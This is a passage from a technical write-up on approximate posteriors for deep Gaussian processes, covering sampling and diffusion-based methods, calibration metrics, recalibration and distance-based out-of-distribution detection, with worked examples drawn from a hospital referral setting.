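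$$\Delta u=\epsilon r,\qquad \Delta r=\epsilon\nabla\log p(u,y)-\epsilon Cr+\text{noise},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size and $C$ is a friction coefficient. The gradient pulls the particle towards probable values, and the noise keeps it moving among them. A minibatch is enough to estimate the gradient.

Their procedure runs 20,000 burn-in iterations, during which it also fits the hyperparameters to a moving window of recent samples. It then fixes the hyperparameters and saves every 50th state until it has 200 samples. On 60,000 molecules from the Harvard Clean Energy Project, this gave a test log-likelihood of −0.83, compared with −1.25 for the best DSVI model.

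Havasi and colleagues also used the samples to study the posterior's shape. In a noise-free toy problem with two modes, SGHMC explored both, while DSVI fitted only one, depending on its starting values. On every regression dataset they examined, some inducing values failed a test for Gaussian shape. But that test assumes independent draws from a converged sampler, and non-Gaussian inducing values need not change the predictions.

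SGHMC does not target the exact posterior. Havasi and colleagues replace $\log p(u,y)$ with the lower bound

$$\mathbb E_{p(f\mid u)}[\log p(y\mid f)]+\log p(u),$$

which makes the target the best $q(u)$ of any shape under DSVI's own bound. In the one-observation example with the inducing point at $x=1$, a perfect run would give a variance of 0.03 at that point, just as DSVI does, although the exact value is 0.64. Agreement between the two methods is therefore no evidence that there are enough inducing points.

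*Sparse Gaussian Processes Revisited* (2020) takes the logarithm after averaging, which gives 0.64 in this example. It also samples the inducing inputs and hyperparameters, which accounts for uncertainty more completely. A builder who wants to isolate approximation error, however, should hold both fixed.

### When the sampler is not a reference

Ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo accepts or rejects each proposed move, which corrects the error from taking finite steps. SGHMC skips this check. A simpler relative, Langevin sampling, shows the consequence. If each step moves $u$ by $\eta\nabla\log p$ and adds noise of variance $2\eta$, the samples from a Gaussian target of variance $s^2$ settle at a variance of

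$$\frac{s^2}{1-\eta/(2s^2)}.$$

With $\eta=0.01$, the sampler gives a variance of 1.005 to an unknown whose true variance is 1. It gives 0.02 to one whose true variance is 0.01, so it doubles the variance where the data are most informative.

Correlation between samples makes a variance estimate less precise. With 200 independent Gaussian draws, the standard error of the estimate is 10% of the true variance. If successive saved draws have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error rises to about 31%, which is too large to confirm that DSVI's variance is 20% too low.

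Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes*, reimplemented SGHMC and found that its test likelihood was worse than DSVI's on five of six datasets. A converged sampler could give this result if the model is wrong, but it is also possible that the sampler had not converged.

Reports of SGHMC's speed also conflict. Havasi and colleagues found that it completed 20,000 iterations 1.6 times faster than DSVI on the Protein dataset. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (*Diffusion Bridge Variational Inference for Deep Gaussian Processes*, 2025) measured 1.14 seconds per iteration for SGHMC and 0.34 for DSVI, using three layers on MNIST.

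It helps to test the sampler first on a single-layer model with Gaussian noise, where the exact posterior is a known Gaussian. If its means and variances are wrong for this model, there is no reason to trust them for a deep one. The sampler that Lindinger and colleagues used failed this test.

### Implicit and diffusion posteriors

An implicit posterior, which Yu and colleagues introduced for deep Gaussian processes in 2019, uses a neural network to turn random noise into inducing values. The network can produce almost any distribution, but nobody can evaluate its density, so the KL term needs an estimate. A second network, the discriminator $D$, learns to distinguish these values from draws from the prior. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2024), in *Sparse Inducing Points in Deep Gaussian Processes*, write the resulting objective as

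$$\mathbb E_q[\log p(y\mid U)-D(U)].$$

If the discriminator is perfectly trained, its output equals $\log q(U)-\log p(U)$ and the objective is the ordinary variational bound. If it cannot distinguish the two distributions, its output is about zero, and the objective barely penalizes $q(U)$ for moving away from the prior. A high value of the objective may therefore reflect a weak discriminator.

Xu, Zeng and Paisley proposed denoising diffusion variational inference (DDVI) to avoid this contest between networks. Gradually adding noise to a posterior draw would turn it into Gaussian noise. DDVI learns to run that process backwards, using a network $s_\phi$ to estimate the score, the gradient of the log density at each noise level. One step of length $\Delta t$ is

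$$U\leftarrow U+\big[g(t)^2s_\phi(U,t)-f(U,t)\big]\Delta t+g(t)\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $f$ and $g$ set the drift and noise of the forward process, and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian.

Image generators learn the score from example images, but there are no example draws from the posterior. DDVI simulates its own trajectories instead and minimises the KL divergence from their distribution to that of the true reverse process. A helper process with the same noising rule but a Gaussian start makes the calculation possible. At time $t$ its variance $\kappa_t$ is known and its score is $-U/\kappa_t$, so the bound can include the penalty

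$$\frac12\int_0^1 g(t)^2\,\mathbb E\left\|s_\phi(U_t,t)+\frac{U_t}{\kappa_t}\right\|^2dt.$$

A diffusion posterior can represent two peaks, but its training minimises the divergence in the same direction as DSVI and can still settle on one. This happens because trajectories that never reach the other peak provide no gradient towards it.

DDVI starts its trajectories from a Gaussian centred at zero, whereas the diffusion bridge method of 2025 learns the centre with a network that takes each layer's inducing inputs. On the Concrete dataset, Xu and colleagues found that this reduced the average sum of squared steps from 12.167 to 0.368. A shorter path makes training easier, but its endpoint is not necessarily closer to the posterior.

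In the 2025 experiments, both diffusion methods beat DSVI throughout. Three-layer models trained with DSVI, DDVI and the bridge had accuracies of 97.17%, 98.84% and 99.02% on MNIST. For restoring face images with 75% of their pixels missing, the negative log-likelihoods were 1.49, 1.17 and 1.12 in the same order, where lower is better. The bridge took 0.41 seconds per training step on MNIST, about 20% longer than DSVI.

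The 2026 experiments, by an overlapping group of researchers, gave different results. The table compares two-layer models on two particle-physics datasets by area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Method | SUSY, 2025 | HIGGS, 2025 | SUSY, 2026 | HIGGS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSVI | 0.876 | 0.830 | 0.872 | 0.798 |
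| SGHMC | 0.879 | 0.842 | 0.869 | 0.793 |
| Implicit posterior | 0.879 | 0.843 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| DDVI | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.855 | 0.684 |
| Diffusion bridge | 0.885 | 0.851 | 0.872 | 0.804 |

Every method beat DSVI in 2025, but in 2026 only the bridge did, and only on HIGGS. The implicit posterior labelled nearly every case positive in 2026. The 2026 experiments differed in several ways, including new code and 200,000 rows per dataset instead of millions. A method whose ranking depends this much on the implementation needs its own checks before it can serve as a reference for DSVI.

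According to Xu and colleagues in 2026, the training recipe for both diffusion methods drops the average of $\log q$ from the objective and gradually raises the weight on the prior. Dropping that average directly affects the variance, because that term favours spread-out samples. The remaining terms, $\log p(y\mid U)+\log p(U)$, are highest when every sample sits at the posterior's peak. The builder should check which objective the code optimises.

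### Onsager–Machlup transport

The newest method, from May 2026, removes the random steps. It draws a starting value near a learned centre and moves it along a deterministic path, $dU/d\tau=v_\phi(U,\tau)$, usually in ten steps. The loss is

$$-\mathbb E[\log p(y\mid U_1)]+\frac\alpha2\int_0^1\mathbb E\big\|v_\phi(U_\tau,\tau)-v_{\rm ref}(U_\tau,\tau)\big\|^2d\tau,$$

where $v_{\rm ref}$ is the velocity of a reference process derived from the diffusion bridge. It has a closed form, so no network has to learn a score. The penalty is called the Onsager–Machlup action, and the experiments set its weight $\alpha$ to 1.

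Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this loss is not an evidence lower bound. It contains neither the Gaussian process prior on the inducing values nor a term that rewards spread. A simplified case shows how this affects the variance. Return to the 20 patients who share one function value, with a noise variance of 1 and an exact posterior variance of 0.048, and let their outcomes average zero. Let the starting values $u_0$ have variance 1 and the reference velocity be zero. Each path then ends at the $u_1$ that minimises

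$$\frac{20u_1^2}{2}+\frac{(u_1-u_0)^2}{2},$$

which is $u_0/21$. The final variance is $1/21^2\approx0.0023$, about 21 times too small. It shrinks as $1/n^2$ when data accumulate, while the exact variance shrinks as $1/n$.

The published algorithm evaluates the penalty at points drawn from the reference process, not along the sampler's path. If the velocity is $bu$ with constant $b$, the loss becomes $10e^{2b}+b^2/2$, and minimizing it gives a final variance of 0.067, which is too large. A network in a deep model may behave differently, but neither version of the loss has the exact posterior as its optimum.

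The test scores are nevertheless good. These are average negative log-likelihoods for two-layer models:

| Dataset | DSVI | DDVI | Diffusion bridge | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.904 | 1.210 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| Boston | 0.799 | 0.712 | 0.686 | 0.727 |
| Energy | 0.629 | 0.572 | 0.495 | 0.562 |
| QSAR | 1.028 | 1.271 | 1.006 | 1.004 |
| Concrete | 0.832 | 1.025 | 0.675 | 0.732 |
| Power | 0.017 | 0.656 | 0.125 | 0.006 |
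| Protein | 1.253 | 1.146 | 1.145 | 1.106 |

Transport beat DSVI on all seven datasets, although the differences on QSAR and Power were small. Transport took 1.17 times as long as DSVI to train on Protein, compared with 1.15 for DDVI and 1.28 for the bridge. In paired tests over ten random seeds, transport significantly beat the bridge only on Power and Protein, and only the Protein difference remained significant under the strictest correction for multiple comparisons. The baselines' results also vary between experiments. The bridge's average error on Protein is 0.760 in the main comparison and 0.844 in another, and this difference is larger than the one between the bridge's 0.760 and transport's 0.731.

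On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, transport reduced DSVI's negative log-likelihood from 14.2 to 7.0. Assigning every class the same probability would give $\log100\approx4.6$, so both models were severely overconfident on some images.

The most striking result comes from a toy test with input-dependent noise. Xu and colleagues generated 180 points from a smooth curve, with 70% of them in the middle half of the range. The noise standard deviation rose from 0.05 in the middle to about 0.93 at the edges. The correlation between the predicted and true noise standard deviations was −0.54 for DSVI and +0.88 for transport. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian posterior, whose variance they say cannot change with the input.

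That explanation does not fit the model they used, a single Gaussian process with one noise level. Its exact posterior is Gaussian, and with fixed hyperparameters the variance should be smallest in the middle, where the data points are concentrated. DSVI's band was widest there, which suggests that the fit had not reached its optimum. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues showed that starting values alone can easily spoil a DSVI fit in deep models, so a baseline needs the same checks as the method meant to improve on it.

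Transport did order the inputs better, but its predicted standard deviation never fell below 0.43, more than eight times the true noise in the middle. A closed-form Gaussian process would have been the natural reference for both posteriors, and a likelihood with input-dependent noise would have addressed the actual problem.

### Diagnostics that need no second method

Restarting DSVI from several random seeds can reveal separate modes. If two explanations fit equally well and each run finds one at random, five runs have a 1 in 16 chance of all finding the same one. Restarts also expose failed fits, such as the one DDVI run out of ten on Power that stalled at an error of about 1, roughly what a constant prediction would give. But they cannot reveal that every run underestimates the variance. If two unknowns each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, every mean-field run gives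 them variances of 0.19 instead.

Importance weights can reveal that failure. The weight for a draw $u$ from $q$ is $p(y,u)/q(u)$, which is constant if $q$ is the exact posterior. In the correlated example, the weights have a power-law tail with a shape index of 0.9. Their variance is infinite when the index is above 0.5, and practitioners commonly distrust an approximation when the index is above 0.7.

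Importance weights don't reveal a Posterior peak that $q$ has missed, although restarts can. If $q$ covers only one peak of the earlier two-peaked posterior, nearly every draw gets the same weight, so the diagnostic looks perfect even though the variance is 26 times too small.

Importance weights are also hard to interpret when there are many unknowns. Suppose 1,000 independent inducing values each have a variance 10% too small. The average squared weight, relative to the squared mean, is then about 500, so 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of only about 20. This suggests a very poor approximation, yet a 10% error in the variances may hardly affect referrals. In a deep model, computing $p(y,u)$ also requires averaging over all patients' hidden values jointly, which is another reason to use a small subset.

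The simulations suggested for choosing β can also isolate approximation error if the builder draws each function from the fitted model's prior and refits DSVI with the hyperparameters that generated the data. The model is then correct, so 95% intervals from the exact posterior would cover the function 95% of the time, averaged over many simulations. Any systematic departure from 95% comes from the approximation or its optimisation.

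The results should be separated by type of patient, because an average can hide errors in opposite directions. In the example with two layer corrections, nominal 95% intervals cover the truth 99.3% of the time for the observed patient and 90.4% for the new one, which average to about 95%. Patients in one simulated dataset share a function, so the number of datasets determines how precisely coverage is estimated. At 95% coverage, the standard error for a given patient is 2.2 percentage points with 100 datasets and 1.1 with 400, which is small enough to detect a drop to 90%.

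A second set of simulations should let DSVI learn the hyperparameters in each run. If coverage falls only in this set, a richer posterior over the inducing values is unlikely to restore it, and the builder should look at how the hyperparameters are chosen.

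## Measuring calibration

Simulations can isolate the errors of the approximation, because the builder knows which model generated the data. With real patients, the kernel, the likelihood and the approximation may all be wrong, and the hospital needs the variance to match the resulting errors. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities or intervals agree with observed frequencies. But a model can pass the usual calibration tests while giving every patient the same variance, and that variance is useless for deciding whom to refer.

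### Four measures

Let $\mu_i$ and $s_i^2$ be the predicted mean and total variance (function plus noise) for test patient $i$, and let $z_i=(y_i-\mu_i)/s_i$ be the standardised residual. The **coverage** of an interval at level $\alpha$ is the share of outcomes that fall inside it:

$$\hat C(\alpha)=\frac{\text{number of patients with }|z_i|\le q_\alpha}{n}.$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the distance from zero within which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability $\alpha$. For 95% intervals it is 1.96, and coverage far above 95% means that the intervals are too wide. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (2026) also reports the mean and median of $z_i^2$ as checks. If the predictions are calibrated and Gaussian, the mean should be near 1 and the median near 0.45, although the paper gives 1 for both.

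**Expected calibration error (ECE)** condenses many such comparisons into one number. For regression it is the average of $|\hat C(\alpha)-\alpha|$ over several levels. For classification, the tester sorts predictions into bins by their stated confidence and compares the confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\big|.$$

**Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** scores the whole predictive distribution. For a Gaussian prediction, patient $i$ contributes

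$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi s_i^2)+\frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2s_i^2}.$$

It is a proper scoring rule, which means that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution.

**Sharpness** describes how concentrated the predictions are, regardless of the outcomes. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives the standard advice from Gneiting and colleagues, which is to make predictions as sharp as possible subject to calibration.

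### How a useless model passes

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are easy to predict and half are hard. The best possible predictions have an error variance of 0.1 for the easy patients and 0.9 for the hard ones, and the outcomes in each group are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares three models. Calibration error is the average gap over intervals at 50%, 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. For the last column, we assume the hospital refers the half of its patients with the highest predicted variance, breaking ties at random.

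| Model | 95% coverage | Calibration error | NLL | Mean predicted variance | Mean squared error for patients not referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean and variance for everyone | 95.0% | 0 | 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Best means, variance 0.5 for everyone | 92.8% | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best means and correct variances | 95.0% | 0 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first model is perfectly calibrated, even within each group, but it never uses a test result, so it is as useless for referrals as a model after posterior collapse. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) makes the same point about weather forecasters. A forecaster who uses only long-term averages can be as well calibrated as an ideal one, and the two differ only in the information they use.

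A classifier can also be well calibrated without distinguishing one input from another. If a fifth of recordings show a seizure, a model that gives every recording a 20% probability of seizure predicts "no seizure" with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

Stricter definitions do not remove the problem. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes that a model which always predicts zero can still satisfy variance calibration, because its variance can account for all its errors. The paper proposes a stronger condition, that the outcomes of patients with the same predicted mean and variance must have that mean and variance. The first model in the table also meets this condition, because it gives every patient the same prediction.

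In the second row, the 95% intervals cover nearly every easy patient but only 86% of the hard ones, and the average coverage of 92.8% makes the error look small. The second and third models also have the same mean predicted variance, although only the third predicts larger variances for hard patients than for easy ones. A better summary here is the coefficient of variation of the predicted standard deviations (their spread divided by their mean), which *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks* (2019) recommends. It is 0 for the second model and 0.5 for the third. However, a high value does not prove that the uncertainty estimates are good, because variances assigned at random would also produce one.

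NLL ranks the three models correctly. It separates the first from the third because, among forecasts whose outcomes exactly follow each forecast's distribution, a lower proper loss is equivalent to greater sharpness (*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, 2020).

NLL's weakness is that it mixes accuracy with calibration. Jankowiak and colleagues called deep sigma point processes better calibrated than variational deep Gaussian processes because their log-likelihoods were higher, often by as much as a nat (one unit of natural log-likelihood) per data point. A Gaussian model loses one nat if its variances are 4.5 times too small, but a perfectly calibrated model also loses one if its errors and standard deviations are 2.7 times as large as another model's.

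A few extreme cases can also dominate the average NLL. The transport method of Xu and colleagues halved DSVI's NLL on the CIFAR-100 images, but in a separate run with a single seed, the ECE fell only from 0.294 to 0.292. They attribute much of the NLL gain to images whose true class had received almost no probability. An image whose true class is given a probability of one in a million has an NLL of about 14 nats. Coverage has the opposite weakness, since it counts all outcomes outside the interval equally, however far outside they fall.

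### Whether larger variances go with larger errors

For referrals, the most useful plot groups test patients into bins by predicted variance and compares the root of the mean variance with the root-mean-square error in each bin. Points should lie near the diagonal and be well spread along it. The spread matters as much as the fit because the constant model, which predicts the same variance for every patient, produces a single point on the diagonal.

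A rank correlation between predicted standard deviation and absolute error tests only whether predictions with larger standard deviations tend to have larger errors. *OmniPred* (2024), a paper on using language models for regression, reports Spearman correlations for an ordinary Gaussian process of 0.31 on a collection of machine-learning tuning problems and 0.05 on a set of synthetic functions. On the synthetic functions, the predicted standard deviation was almost no help in identifying the worse predictions. The value of 0.31 is less poor than it looks, because individual errors are random even when their variance is known exactly. For the same reason, the third model in the table would have an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of only 0.51.

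### A comparison with deep ensembles

Van der Lende and colleagues compared a deep Gaussian process trained with DSVI, a deep sigma point process and a deep ensemble. A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained from different random starting weights. For regression, each network predicts a mean and a variance, and the total variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means. Ensembles are a common baseline, but in *Deep Ensemble as a Gaussian Process Approximate Posterior*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) warn that the disagreement between networks comes from uncontrolled randomness and can easily collapse.

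The regression task was to predict a distance between 0 and 21 angstroms from nine properties of a protein structure, with 45,730 examples. The classification task was to detect epileptic seizures in 11,500 one-second brain recordings with 178 measurements each. Both tasks used a random 80% of the data for training. Van der Lende and colleagues chose the learning rates, architectures and numbers of inducing points by minimising NLL over 20 tuning trials, and kept the KL weight at 1.

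| Model | Protein ECE | Protein NLL | Protein mean absolute error | Seizure ECE | Seizure NLL | Seizure accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Gaussian process | 0.132 | 3.412 | 3.425 | 0.054 | 0.258 | 91.2% |
| Deep sigma point process | 0.026 | 2.985 | 4.016 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 96.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.112 | 3.387 | 5.525 | 0.040 | 0.073 | 97.6% |

On the protein data, the deep Gaussian process had the most accurate predictions but the worst calibration. It was overconfident, with intervals that covered too few outcomes at nearly every level. By contrast, *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) argues that uncertainty accumulates from layer to layer in a deep Gaussian process and can end up too large.

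A model that predicted the overall mean and variance for every protein would have an NLL of about 3.23, given that the targets have a standard deviation of about 6.1 angstroms. The deep Gaussian process and the ensemble both did worse. The deep Gaussian process predicted the means well, so its narrow variances are the likely cause. The ensemble's average error was 61% larger than the deep Gaussian process's, which suggests that its networks had learned little from the inputs.

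The sigma point model's advantage on proteins may have little to do with depth. In the list of tuned settings, the deep Gaussian process has three hidden units, but the sigma point model has no hidden layer. Without one, the sigma points have no hidden values to represent, so the advantage would have to come from training on the predictive likelihood.

The seizure results are closer. With 2,300 test recordings, the standard error of the accuracy alone is about 0.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the gap between the ECEs of 0.035 and 0.040. All three models were well calibrated on this task, and the ensemble had the best NLL and accuracy.

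### Calibration under corrupted inputs

Van der Lende and colleagues then retrained each model with five random seeds and corrupted the test inputs in five ways, at severities from 0 to 0.8:

- adding Gaussian noise to every feature;
- setting random features to zero;
- multiplying all features by a common factor, up to 1.8;
- replacing random values with values of the same feature from other examples;
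- shifting random features by three standard deviations.

The protein results do not support the abstract's claim that deep ensembles are more robust in both performance and calibration. The sigma point model had the lowest ECE at most severities, while the ensemble stayed near 0.11 and the deep Gaussian process started highest and worsened most. The ensemble also had the largest average error over most of the severity range, though the paper describes it as largest at every level. The paper's conclusion that sigma point models often had the best calibration is more accurate for this task.

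The ensemble's stable results are weak evidence in its favor. A model that ignored its inputs would have the same ECE and error at every severity, because corruption would change neither its predictions nor the outcomes. The ensemble's error on proteins fits this pattern, since it was large and roughly constant across severities.

Its robustness on the seizure task is more convincing, because a model with 97.6% accuracy must be using its inputs. It kept the highest accuracy at every severity of corruption. The sigma point model had the lowest median ECE at most severities, but its accuracy fell more sharply and its ECE varied more between runs and corruptions.

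The plots pool all five corruptions, so each severity combines 25 results that may have different causes. Adding noise or large shifts usually moves an input away from the training data, where a Gaussian process should report more variance. But standardised features have mean zero, so zeroing one sets it to its average, and a protein with most of its nine features zeroed can look typical. A variance based on distance would then stay small, even though the model has lost most of its information about the protein.

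### The ablations and the limits of two datasets

Two further experiments varied the number of inducing points and the depth. As the number of inducing points increased from 32 to 512, NLL generally improved, but only up to a certain number. These models had no hidden layers, so the experiment doesn't show how many inducing points the later layers of a deep model need.

Van der Lende and colleagues compared one, two, four and eight hidden layers, each with a single unit and 128 inducing points. More layers tended to worsen the sigma point model's NLL on proteins, but deeper models consistently did better on seizures. The effect of depth might differ with wider layers. Both experiments were scored only by NLL, so it is unclear whether depth changed the means or the variances.

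Two tabular datasets are too few to show which method is better calibrated in general, and van der Lende and colleagues caution against extending their findings to images or text. They also report the main scores without any measure of variation between training runs. The 9,146 test proteins are enough to rule out sampling error as the reason for the gap between 0.132 and 0.026, but a different training run or a better-tuned ensemble could change the ranking. A random split of the seizure data may put seconds from one person's recording in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier than predicting for a new patient.

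### Coverage after re-estimating the noise

Xu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage for DSVI and their transport method on seven regression datasets, including the same protein data. Instead of using the noise variance from training, they estimated it afterwards from the training residuals:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\max\!\big(\mathrm{Var}(y-\hat f)-\bar v,\;10^{-4}\big),$$

where $\hat f$ is the predicted mean and $\bar v$ is the average epistemic variance. These are averages over three seeds, with the gap taken over the same five levels as before:

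| Dataset | DSVI, 50% interval | DSVI, 95% interval | DSVI, average gap | Transport, 50% interval | Transport, 95% interval | Transport, average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 67% | 89% | 0.075 | 66% | 89% | 0.072 |
| Boston | 56% | 94% | 0.023 | 56% | 95% | 0.022 |
| Energy | 28% | 99% | 0.069 | 31% | 99% | 0.065 |
| QSAR | 53% | 95% | 0.009 | 53% | 95% | 0.011 |
| Concrete | 44% | 97% | 0.021 | 45% | 96% | 0.018 |
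| Power | 38% | 98% | 0.040 | 38% | 98% | 0.042 |
| Protein | 28% | 98% | 0.068 | 29% | 98% | 0.063 |

On average over the five levels, both methods stayed within 0.08 of nominal coverage on every dataset, but individual intervals missed it by as much as 0.22. Xu and colleagues say the gap was below 0.025 on five of the seven datasets, but their table shows this for only three.

The protein errors do not look Gaussian. DSVI's 50% intervals covered 28% of outcomes and its 80% intervals covered 85%, so 57% of outcomes lay between 0.67 and 1.28 predicted standard deviations from the mean, compared with 30% for a Gaussian. Outcomes apparently tend to fall on either side of the prediction rather than close to it. Changing the variance of a Gaussian cannot represent this pattern.

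The two methods differ by at most 0.005 in average gap, but this does not show that their epistemic variances are equally good, because the noise formula nearly guarantees similar coverage. If the training residuals have a variance of 0.70, an average epistemic variance of 0.01 gives a noise estimate of 0.69, and an average epistemic variance of 0.30 gives a noise estimate of 0.40. The average total variance is 0.70 in both cases, although one epistemic variance is 30 times the other.

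Average coverage can be correct even when the epistemic variance is badly wrong for the patients who matter most. Suppose the noise variance is 0.68, and the true epistemic variance is 0.02 for 95% of patients and 0.52 for the other 5%. A model that gives every patient a total variance of 0.725 matches the true average. Its 95% intervals cover 95.4% of the common group and 87.2% of the rare group, which averages to 95.0%. If the model also reports an epistemic variance of 0.02 for everyone, its estimate for the rare group is 26 times too small, and the overall coverage does not reveal the error.

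The re-estimated noise may also explain why DSVI looks much better here than in the comparison by van der Lende and colleagues, where it was overconfident on the same protein data. The two implementations differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. A hospital should test the intervals its own software will report, with the noise variance it will use.

### A test protocol

The builder should run the following tests with several training seeds and compare every model with two simple baselines, a constant prediction and a single-layer sparse Gaussian process.

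1. **Random split.** Report coverage at several levels, NLL, average error and the spread of the predicted variances. Break the results down by patient group. This test shows how the model does on patients like those in the training data.
2. **Distance-ordered split.** Use the extrapolation test described for structured posteriors, with several directions, and report the same measures as for the random split.
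3. **Corrupted inputs.** Choose corruptions that could happen at the hospital, such as a missing blood test or a result in the wrong units. Report each one separately, and show the error alongside the ECE so that a model which ignores its inputs does not appear robust.
4. **Bins by predicted variance.** Compare the average squared error with the average variance in each bin. Then repeat with bins based on the epistemic part alone, where errors should still rise from bin to bin.
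5. **A strong baseline that is not a Gaussian process.** A deep ensemble is a reasonable choice if the builder tunes it as carefully as the main model. If it can't beat the constant prediction, it is not yet a baseline.

The fourth test needs many patients when the noise variance is much larger than the epistemic variance. With $n$ patients in a bin and Gaussian errors, the average squared error has a standard error of about $\sqrt{2/n}$ times its expected value. If the noise variance is 0.70 and the epistemic variance is 0.05, the expected squared error is 0.75. Separating 0.75 from 0.70 by three standard errors takes about 4,000 patients in the bin. With 200 patients, the standard error is 0.075, which is larger than the epistemic variance.

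### Recalibration and its limits

If the variances are consistently too small or too large, the builder can correct them with held-out patients who took no part in training. The simplest method multiplies every total variance by

$$c=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i^2,$$

which is the factor that gives the held-out patients the highest Gaussian likelihood. If errors are on average twice as large in square as the model predicted, $c$ is 2. With 200 held-out patients, its standard error is about 10%. A third set of patients should then test the corrected variances.

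For classifiers, temperature scaling does a similar job by dividing the model's scores by one fitted constant before converting them to probabilities. Lee and Kim compared it with two more flexible methods on 3,671 radar images, with test images taken from different viewing angles than the training images. Temperature scaling worked best at every training set size. Isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from stated to observed probabilities, and Bayesian binning helped little or made calibration worse. With a tenth of the training images, changing one prior setting that the user has to choose reduced the ECE of Bayesian binning from 0.30 to 0.06.

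Multiplying every variance by the same factor doesn't change which patients have the highest variance, so a hospital that refers the top 10% would refer the same people before and after recalibration. Scaling the function variance and the noise separately doesn't change the ranking either if the noise is the same for everyone, because the ranking still depends only on the function variance. The constant model remains constant after recalibration.

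Recalibration can also make the variance worse for unfamiliar patients. In the earlier example with two layer corrections and a noise variance of 0.211, suppose the held-out data are repeat measurements of the observed patient. The mean-field variance for such a measurement is 0.59 and the true one is 0.41, so recalibration multiplies all variances by 0.70:

| Patient | True variance | Mean-field | Mean-field after recalibration |
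|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| New | 3.11 | 2.30 | 1.60 |

The test on familiar patients now gives a perfect result, while the variance for the new patient has gone from 26% too small to 49% too small.

Even with more elaborate methods, measured calibration depends on which patients the average includes. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) studies Bayesian and conformal recalibration. Conformal methods set the width of intervals from the errors on known cases. The paper defines calibration as agreement between nominal and observed coverage, averaged over inputs, so coverage can still be poor for a rare group when the average is right.

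The builder can fit a separate variance factor for each clinic or diagnosis. This can correct a group whose variances are too small and change the order of patients by variance. Each factor requires held-out outcomes from its group, so the builder cannot fit one for a kind of patient with no recorded outcomes. With 50 patients in a group, the standard error of the factor is about 20%.

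## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The hospital needs a warning when a patient is of a kind with no recorded outcomes, because the prediction may have no basis in the data. Such patients are out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning they come from a different distribution than the training data. A single Gaussian process gives this warning through high variance, but adding a second layer can remove the warning.

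### How a single layer registers distance

In a sparse Gaussian process, the variance left over when the inducing values are known, $r(x)$, indicates when an input is unlike the training data. With a squared-exponential kernel, $r(x)$ returns to the prior variance far from the inducing inputs, even without any outcomes from distant patients.

A Gaussian process's predictive variance returns to its prior value far from the training data only if the kernel decays with distance. A stationary kernel, which depends only on the difference between two inputs, need not decay. The cosine kernel $k(x,x')=\cos(x-x')$ is stationary, but after one observation at $x=0$ with noise variance 0.01, the predictive variance at $x=2\pi$ is about 0.01, the same as at $x=0$.

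Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if some summary of its uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. Their classic example is the Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel. Even in this model, the kernel determines the distance, so if it gives a blood test zero weight, an unusual result on that test cannot raise the model's uncertainty about a patient.

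### How a second layer loses the signal

In a two-layer model with one hidden unit, zero means and unit kernel settings, a distant patient's hidden value $h$ is a standard Gaussian, so about 95% of its draws lie between −2 and 2. If the training patients' hidden values cover the same range, the second layer's inducing points will cover it too, and most draws will be close to one of them.

The table gives the second layer's $r(h)$ for the distant patient, averaged over the draws:

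| Inducing points in the second layer | Average r(h) |
|---|---|
| One, at 0 | 0.42 |
| Three, at −2, 0 and 2 | 0.18 |
| Five, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0.01 |

In a single-layer model, $r$ would be 1 for this patient. Adding inducing points makes the second layer a better approximation but also removes nearly all of its information about how far an input is from the training data. Part of this loss comes from the prior's correlation between distant inputs, and the rest comes from better coverage of the hidden space.

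Popescu and colleagues observed this in a trained model. Their training inputs lay between −5 and 5, and the hidden layer mapped them to values between about −2.5 and 2.5. For an input at −7.5, the first layer's $r$ was high, as it should be. But the sampled hidden values fell among those of the training data, and the final $r$ was close to zero.

The remaining term is the spread of the predicted means, $\mathrm{Var}[\mu(h)]$. If the last layer's mean rises by about 1 per unit of $h$, the distant patient gets a function variance of about 1, and a threshold of 0.5 flags the patient. If the mean rises by only 0.2, the variance is about 0.05, which is well below the threshold. Ranking patients by variance might still pick out the distant patient, because 0.05 is roughly six times the value for a familiar patient with a hidden variance of 0.01.

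Popescu and colleagues derive a condition for the distant patient to have the larger variance. Let $V$ be the familiar patient's hidden variance, $m$ that patient's hidden mean, and $\sigma_1^2$ the hidden layer's prior variance. The condition is

$$\left(\frac{\mu'(m)}{\mu'(0)}\right)^2\le\frac{\sigma_1^2}{V}.$$

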